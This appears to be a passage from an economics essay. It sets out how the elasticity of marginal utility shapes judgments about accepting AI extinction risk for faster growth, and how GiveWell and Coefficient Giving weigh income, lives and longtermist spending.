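Raising η from 1 to 1.25, as Freeman and Groom recommended for a discount rate, cuts the acceptable risk by more than half. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the left side would start at 5, and for every η in the table society should never begin.

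At an η of 0.5, the model has no stopping point. Wellbeing eventually grows by about 5% a year while the chance of survival falls by only 1%, so another year always looks worthwhile, even though never stopping makes human extinction almost certain. Few people would accept that, even among those who chose a low η because they object to redistribution.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches similar results. When η, which it treats as risk aversion, is above 1, a planner should accept very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. When η is 1 or less, the planner should accept far more risk, and the amount depends much more on how fast the economy grows. It quotes Jones's explanation that "life becomes increasingly valuable" as people get richer.

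It also considers a risk that builds up as the economy grows. The average time to extinction is then √(π ÷ (2 × *s* × g)), where *s* measures how strongly growth raises the danger. With *s* at 0.01, humanity would last 89 years on average at 2% growth and 40 years at 10%. For a planner with an η well above 1, AI is almost never worth it under these assumptions. A higher δ could strengthen the case for or against AI, because it reduces the weight given to both distant extinction and distant riches.

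### Why longer lives change the answer

AI might also cure diseases, and Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if it lets them live longer. The next table compares a future without AI, in which income grows by 2% a year, with one in which AI raises growth to 10% but carries a single risk of extinction at the start. It counts only people alive today, who have 40 years left on average, and sets δ to zero. The figures are the highest risk they should accept:

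| η | Faster growth | Unlimited income at once | Faster growth and 80 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | Anything below 100% | 76% |
| 1.25 | 17% | 33% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 18% | 57% |
| 2 | 5% | 8% | 53% |

At η = 2, unlimited wealth is worth a risk of only 8%, while 40 more years of life are worth a risk of about 50%. An extra year of life doesn't lose its value as income rises, so the limit on the value of extra wealth doesn't apply to it. HM Treasury used the same reasoning when it left the wealth effect out of its discount rate for health, which lowered the rate to 1.5%. Freeman and Groom would instead let the monetary value of health rise with income and apply the ordinary discount rate, though they expect the two methods to give similar results in practice.

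The last column depends on how patient people are. If they discount their own future by 2% a year, the acceptable risk at η = 2 falls from 53% to about 33%. The column also assumes that AI is the only way to get the extra years. If ordinary medicine would provide half of them anyway, only the other half should count as a benefit of AI.

### What this means for longtermists

Like Bostrom's argument about timing, the last table leaves out everyone who isn't alive yet. Longer lives look much less important once future people are counted. If the population stays the same size, doubling everyone's lifespan means fewer births and leaves the total number of years lived unchanged, whereas extinction would prevent all of those years from being lived.

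Suppose humanity would otherwise last another 1,000 years on average, with a constant population and no pure time preference, and that growth stops when people are 1,000 times as rich as today. Reaching that level takes 345 years at 2% growth and 69 years at 10%, so if AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, people get there almost three centuries sooner. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking for that speedup. The last column shows the highest risk that people already 1,000 times as rich as today should take to become another ten times richer.

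| η | Reaching the rich future sooner | Making it ten times richer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | 15% |
| 1.25 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.01% |

At η = 2, it would be wrong to accept even a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction to multiply everyone's enormous income by ten. A longtermist with a high η should therefore care much more about whether people survive than about how rich they become. A high η also weakens Cowen's case for growth as a benefit to later generations, but only for growth that comes after people are already rich.

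The cap on growth matters most at η = 1. If incomes kept growing by 10% a year for as long as humanity lasted, the acceptable risk in the first row would be 75% instead of 6.6%. Over 1,000 years, that growth would multiply incomes by more than 10^40, which is physically absurd. An argument for taking a large extinction risk may therefore depend on a growth rate that could not plausibly last.

Someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing can use the earlier table for people alive today instead of this one. On either view, there is still reason to care about anyone who misses out on the boom. At η = 1.25, raising one person's income from $25,000 to $500,000 a year does eight times as much good as raising another's from $50 million to $500 million, and costs about a thousandth as much.

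Helping the poorest would cost little in such a rich world. If a tenth of the population had incomes of $25,000 and everyone else had $50 million, raising the poorest tenth to $500,000 would take about 0.1% of total income. Whether they got it would depend on who controlled the money and whether anyone could make those people share it. A longtermist who works on how AI's gains are owned and taxed may therefore do more good than one who tries to increase the total.

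### Doubts about incomes nobody has observed

These conclusions apply η to incomes far above the range where there is evidence for it. Layard and colleagues left out the highest incomes, and there is no survey data from a country where the average income is $50 million.

Suppose η is 1.25 up to an income of $500,000, ten times today's median. Above that, it might stay at 1.25, fall to 1 or rise to 2, and data on ordinary incomes would fit all three equally well. Going from $500,000 to $50 million would then be worth 1.5, 2.6 or 0.6 years of today's median income, respectively. The highest figure is nearly five times the lowest, so an analyst should show results for several utility functions, not just for several values of a constant η.

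The things people can buy will also change. Economists estimate η by comparing people who could all buy roughly the same things. A king in 1400 with a hundred times a farmer's income still couldn't buy antibiotics. If AI makes it possible to buy a cure for dementia, the dollars that pay for it may be worth far more than the formula predicts. Jones's result about longer lives is an example, because the calculation captures the value of the extra years only if health and money enter it separately.

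Goods that AI can't give to everyone, such as the best view in the city or a higher rank than one's neighbours, could have the opposite effect. If rich people spend much of their money competing for these goods, growth that makes everyone richer will add less to wellbeing than we would expect from the effect of a raise on one person.

The models also use η to measure dislike of risk, and Hammitt would object to that. Someone might think money keeps most of its value at high incomes and still refuse to gamble with everyone's life. The assumed value of a year of life matters as much as η. If a year were worth ten years' income instead of six, society in Jones's simplest model should never start using AI at any η of 1 or more.

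Doubts about how much a dollar is worth at very high incomes don't affect the weight given to benefits for people who stay poor. Surveys cover plenty of people on $25,000, and a dollar would still be worth about twice as much to them as to someone on today's median income, whatever it was worth to someone on $50 million.

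## How charitable funders compare rich, poor and future people

A charity that gives money abroad has no tax system to help the people it passes over, so the argument for leaving redistribution to taxes doesn't apply to it. It has to decide how a poor family's extra income compares with a child's life or a laboratory discovery. Two organisations publish the numbers they use for these comparisons. GiveWell recommends health and poverty programmes to donors, and Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) makes grants on behalf of very rich donors.

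### GiveWell's units

GiveWell's basic unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. A doubling counts as 1 whether it takes someone from $300 to $600 or from $3,000 to $6,000, which amounts to assuming that η is 1. GiveWell (2025) weights other outcomes against it:

| Outcome | Units |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Preventing the loss of a year of healthy life to disability | 2.3 |
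| Saving a newborn | 84 |
| Saving a five-year-old | 134 |
| Saving a 40-year-old | 86 |

A five-year-old's life counts as 134 in any country, whatever the parents could afford to pay.

GiveWell used to rely on its staff's opinions to weigh preventing deaths against raising incomes. In 2019 it paid for a survey of about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya, who valued preventing deaths more highly, relative to income, than the staff did. IDinsight, the research firm that ran the survey, reports that a substantial share of respondents chose to save another life however many people would have received cash instead. GiveWell then adjusted the weights for age, relying most heavily on the answers of about 70 large donors. It says it isn't satisfied with the result, and it commissioned new studies in 2025.

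How much funders value income relative to saving lives strongly affects which programmes get money. If GiveWell gave income twice as much weight, a programme for raising incomes that now scores 6 would score 12. A life-saving programme that now scores 10 would also score 12, because part of its score comes from healthier children earning more as adults.

These scores are multiples of a benchmark, the good done by giving cash to someone who lives on $2.15 a day. The $2.15 is adjusted for low prices in poor countries, so doubling this person's consumption for a year costs about $330. GiveWell (2026) set its threshold at 6 times the benchmark as of May 2026. To meet that threshold, a programme whose only benefit was saving the lives of five-year-olds would have to save each one for about $7,400 or less.

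### Coefficient's dollars

Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines one unit as the good done by giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It sets η at 1, so a dollar to someone who earns $500 counts as 100 units. A year of healthy life counts as 100,000 units, whoever lives it. In most of the studies Coefficient consulted, people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for a healthy year, and Coefficient chose two years.

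In July 2026, Coefficient Giving halved the minimum benefit it requires from grants, from about 2,000 units per dollar to 1,000, so it will now pay up to $100 for a healthy year (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It did this mainly because it expects much more money for global health in future, though it warns that this depends on some very volatile assets. A secondary reason was that if AI makes the world massively richer, poor people will need less help later, so money for global health does more good now.

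GiveWell and Coefficient give similar weight to a year of healthy life relative to extra income. GiveWell values a healthy year as much as 2.3 doublings of someone's income. At η = 1, each doubling is worth about 34,700 of Coefficient's units (50,000 × the natural logarithm of 2), so GiveWell's value is about 80,000 units. Coefficient's is 100,000, about 25% higher.

Coefficient Giving and GiveWell disagree much more about evidence. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that when both assessed a sample of Coefficient's own grants in 2025, Coefficient's estimates were roughly three times as high as GiveWell's. Many of those grants were for policy or research, where someone has to guess the chance of success. One optimistic guess about a lobbying campaign could distort an estimate far more than the choice between valuing a healthy year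 at 80,000 or 100,000.

### One η between people and another over time

An η of 1 is convenient because a 10% raise is then worth the same to everyone, so a funder can compare programmes without knowing how poor the recipients are. But GiveWell has used a higher η to compare the present with the future. GiveWell (2020), a rough internal note, recommends discounting future percentage gains in consumption by 4% a year. An η of 1.59 and growth of 3% a year account for 1.7 percentage points of that rate.

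Nico, a researcher at Founders Pledge, which uses the same framework, shows how the two values conflict. One deworming charity works in Madagascar, where average income is about $500, and Côte d'Ivoire, where it is about $2,500. In the model, doubling a $2,500 income in Côte d'Ivoire today is worth as much as doubling a $500 income in Madagascar today. But if incomes in Madagascar eventually grow to $2,500, doubling one of them then is worth only about 30% as much.

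Using one value of η everywhere would remove the conflict but change the rankings. With η at 1, the charity's score nearly doubles, from 12.1 to 23.2, because most of its benefits arrive years later. Nico thinks the discount rate implies an η of 1.87. At that value, doubling an income in Malawi counts 75 times as much as doubling one in the US, so a funder could no longer ignore how poor the recipients are. *GiveWell's Moral Weights Underweight the Value of Transfers to the Poor* (Ligon and Woolley, 2022) also objects to the logarithm.

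GiveWell's 4% discount rate is also further above the British government's 3% than it looks, because GiveWell applies it to percentage gains. It is equivalent to a rate of more than 7% on gains in dollars, according to Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*.

### A research grant against a cash transfer

Suppose one person lives on $700 a year and another on $70,000. At η = 1, a dollar to the poorer person counts 100 times as much as a dollar to the richer one. At the British η of 1.3, it counts about 400 times as much (100^1.3), and at GiveWell's 1.59, about 1,500 times.

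A foundation can give a dollar to the person on $700 or spend it on research in a rich country. Suppose the grant is worth a full dollar to the scientist, who earns $70,000. To do as much good as the cash, it must also bring other people this much:

| Income of the people who benefit | Needed at η = 1 | Needed at η = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| $70,000 | $99 | $397 |
| $10,000, roughly the world average | $14 | $32 |
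| $700 | $0.99 | $1.00 |

Jones and Summers's cautious estimate of the return to innovation implied that each dollar spent produces about $3 for other people. If all of it went to people with incomes of $70,000, the grant would do 4% as much good as the cash at η = 1 and 1% as much at η = 1.3. For the grant to match the cash at either value, about a third of the $3 would have to reach people with incomes of $700.

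Davidson (2022), in *Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, made a fuller comparison for Open Philanthropy. It starts with a simple version:

1. The world spends about $2 trillion a year on research, and productivity grows by 1% a year. Another $20bn is 1% more research, so growth that year is 1.01%.
2. Everyone's income is then 0.01% higher. Over 50 years and 8 billion people, this does as much good at η = 1 as giving 400 million people a 10% raise for a year.
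3. Handing out the $20bn in cash would give 400 million people on $500 a 10% raise for a year, so research and cash tie.

Davidson then makes the model more realistic by attributing only 40% of productivity growth to research and assuming that some of the benefits never reach poor countries. But higher productivity also lets people afford more machines, which raises incomes further. After these and other changes, a dollar of research is worth 45 of Coefficient's units, compared with 100 for a dollar given to someone with an income of $500.

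A dollar given to someone on $700 is worth 71 units, while Davidson's average for a dollar of research is 45, so research would have to be about 1.6 times as productive to match the cash. Those 45 units are equivalent to about $9 for someone on the world average income. If everyone who benefited from the research had that income, it would do 63% as much good as the cash at η = 1, but only 28% as much at η = 1.3.

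Average research also falls far short of Coefficient's threshold of 1,000. A better-than-average project might reach it, and so might a cheap way to get more research done, such as a campaign for more visas for scientists. Davidson leaves out any harm from research. Counting it could reverse the result for work on dangerous pathogens or some kinds of AI. The estimate also leaves out the chance that research leads sooner to AI that speeds up all other research. That could multiply the benefits many times, but Davidson thought that in such a world, money would be better spent on reducing the risks from AI than on making it arrive sooner.

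Clancy, in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, values progress without weights, by the cash that would compensate people for going without it. If US growth were 2.1% instead of 2% for one year, the extra income would be worth about $765bn over Americans' working lives and the extra health about $479bn. In Coefficient's usual units, the health would count as $170bn, and the income as about $425bn because the average American now produces $90,000 a year rather than $50,000. The total falls by about half, but at a threshold of 1,000 it would still justify spending almost $600m of charitable money. A small benefit to 340 million rich people can therefore compete with aid to the very poor, if somebody can find a cheap enough way to bring it about.

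### When the far future dominates

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that, in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are close to the best for the far future, and most of their benefits come more than a century from now. They reason that there could be an enormous number of future people, and that we can predictably affect them now, for example by making extinction less likely.

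Their main estimate of the expected number of future lives is 10^24, and their most restrictive is 10^14, or ten billion lives a century for a million years. They suggest that $1bn of well-targeted spending on AI safety would cut the chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction by at least 1 in 100,000.

The alternative could be malaria nets, which GiveWell estimates save a life for about $5,500. If the cost didn't rise, $1bn would save about 180,000 people. The table shows how much the same $1bn would have to reduce the risk of extinction to save as many lives:

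| Whose lives count | Number of lives | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 1 in 44,000 |
| Future people, most restrictive estimate | 10^14 | 1 in 550 million |
| Future people, main estimate | 10^24 | 1 in 5.5 billion billion |

At 1 in 100,000, the nets do more good if only people alive now count, since the AI spending would save 80,000 of them on average. If future people also count, the AI spending does about 5,500 times as much good as the nets, even on the restrictive estimate. It would still do more good if the benefits of the nets were multiplied by 400 because the recipients are poor.

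Distributional weights hardly matter on this view. In the formula (*u* × *p*) + *k*, *k* becomes so large that a recipient's income matters mainly as evidence of knock-on effects. This reasoning led Beckstead to favour saving lives in rich countries and Cowen to favour growth. But a longtermist foundation would fund AI safety or pandemic prevention instead, because raising anyone's income is unlikely to be among its best options.

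The 1 in 100,000 figure is the weak point, because nobody can observe how much a research grant changes the chance of extinction. A safety project could even raise the risk if it also helped companies build dangerous systems sooner. The main estimate of 10^24 also depends on a small chance of an enormous future, and many people don't want a tiny probability to outweigh 180,000 lives that are fairly certain to be saved. The restrictive estimate depends less on that small chance, but it still relies on a guess about the effect of the money.

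### How far the argument reaches

Minimal longtermism, as Greaves and Tarsney define it, is the view that a few projects, such as reducing extinction risk, are extremely valuable for the far future and that this settles a few decisions, including where to give the next charitable dollar. Expansive longtermism adds that there are many ways to improve the far future, that they determine the value of our options in nearly every decision, and that this will remain true for decades even as more money goes to the best projects.

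The invented policy loses $6bn a year at η = 1, which is equivalent to 600 lives if a life is valued at $10 million. If 10^14 future lives are at stake, lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 170 billion would make up for a year's loss. An analyst who accepted the expansive version would have to estimate effects that small for every bus lane and minimum wage, and would usually not know even whether they were good or bad.

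Under the minimal version of longtermism, officials can keep using ordinary weights for ordinary policies. Faster deployment of AI might not be an ordinary policy, because it could plausibly change the risk of a catastrophe by much more than 1 in 170 billion. Even a minimal longtermist could therefore think that its effects on the far future matter more than its effects on the income of either group.

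### The strongest individual claim

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, rejects this kind of adding up. Contractualists judge a principle by whether anyone could reasonably reject it, and they compare people's objections one at a time, so a million people's objections to a mild headache don't combine to match one person's objection to dying.

Bob Fischer argued in *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (2023) that a contractualist donor should favour the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, over work on extinction. By GiveWell's figures, a net costs about $6 and prevents about one nine-hundredth of a death. If two people share it, each one's risk of dying falls by about 1 in 1,800. The AI spending lowers each person's risk by 1 in 100,000, so someone who needs a net has a claim more than 50 times as strong. People who haven't been born have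 even weaker claims, because any one of them is very unlikely to benefit, and some would never exist if the donor chose differently.

Contractualism often favours very poor people because they have the most to gain from help, but it doesn't always favour the poorer side. If the invented policy gave a million people $12,000 each and cost 50 million people $100 each, then at η = 1 each winner would gain about 19 times as much wellbeing as each loser lost. If it instead cost 500,000 people $10,000 each and gave 30 million people $400 each, the losers would have by far the stronger claims. A contractualist therefore needs to know how many people share the total gains and losses, whereas a utilitarian looks mainly at the totals.

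The theory has trouble with risk. In an example that Johann Frick discusses, a rescue would save one trapped miner, but the same money spent on safety would prevent more deaths later. Suppose the safety measures would protect 100,000 people from a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, and so save ten lives on average. If we discount each person's claim by their chance of dying without our help, the miner's claim is 10,000 times as strong as anyone else's, and we should save the miner even though ten others would die on average. The same rule would make it hard to object to an AI company that exposed everyone alive to a 1-in-100,000 risk of death in return for a benefit that slightly outweighed that risk for each person, although about 80,000 people would die on average.

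The alternative is to judge by what actually happens to people. Someone will almost certainly die without the safety measures, and that person's claim is as strong as the miner's. But large construction projects also kill someone sooner or later, so this rule could forbid a bridge that saves millions of people ten minutes a day. Emma Curran has argued that future people usually have very weak claims to protection from catastrophe under either approach. Contractualists therefore have a consistent reason to prefer the nets, but they have not yet found a convincing rule for risks spread over many people, the kind AI is most likely to create.

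### Splitting the budget

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four outlooks that guide its grants: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. Coefficient divides its money among them according to how credible each seems, rather than converting everything into one unit, and says it has no precise formula. One reason is that people who disagree about whose welfare counts may have no common scale. The other is that the best opportunities in any field run out, so even a funder with a single scale might spread its money.

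Coefficient Giving directed over $1bn in 2025, and its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46m to $157m in a year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). At the average $3,500 to $5,500 that GiveWell's top programmes spend to save a life, $157m could have saved roughly 29,000 to 45,000 people. For 2026, Coefficient committed $1bn to GiveWell's recommendations alone, which it described as a one-off surge.

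Coefficient's leaders disagree about whether GiveWell's well-tested programmes deserve extra credit as a hedge against Coefficient's riskier bets. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, thinks they have some extra value for this reason, while Otis Reid, who runs global health work, thinks the cost-effectiveness figures already account for that value.

Splitting the budget first means that distributional weights help decide whether a health grant goes to Malawi or California but have much less influence over how much money goes to health and how much to AI safety. Coefficient Giving has good reasons not to claim a precise exchange rate between the two, but it acknowledges that it still faces some "zero-sum budget decisions" between worldviews. Whenever it moves $5,500 from nets to AI safety, it implicitly judges that the research is worth at least the one life the nets would have saved.
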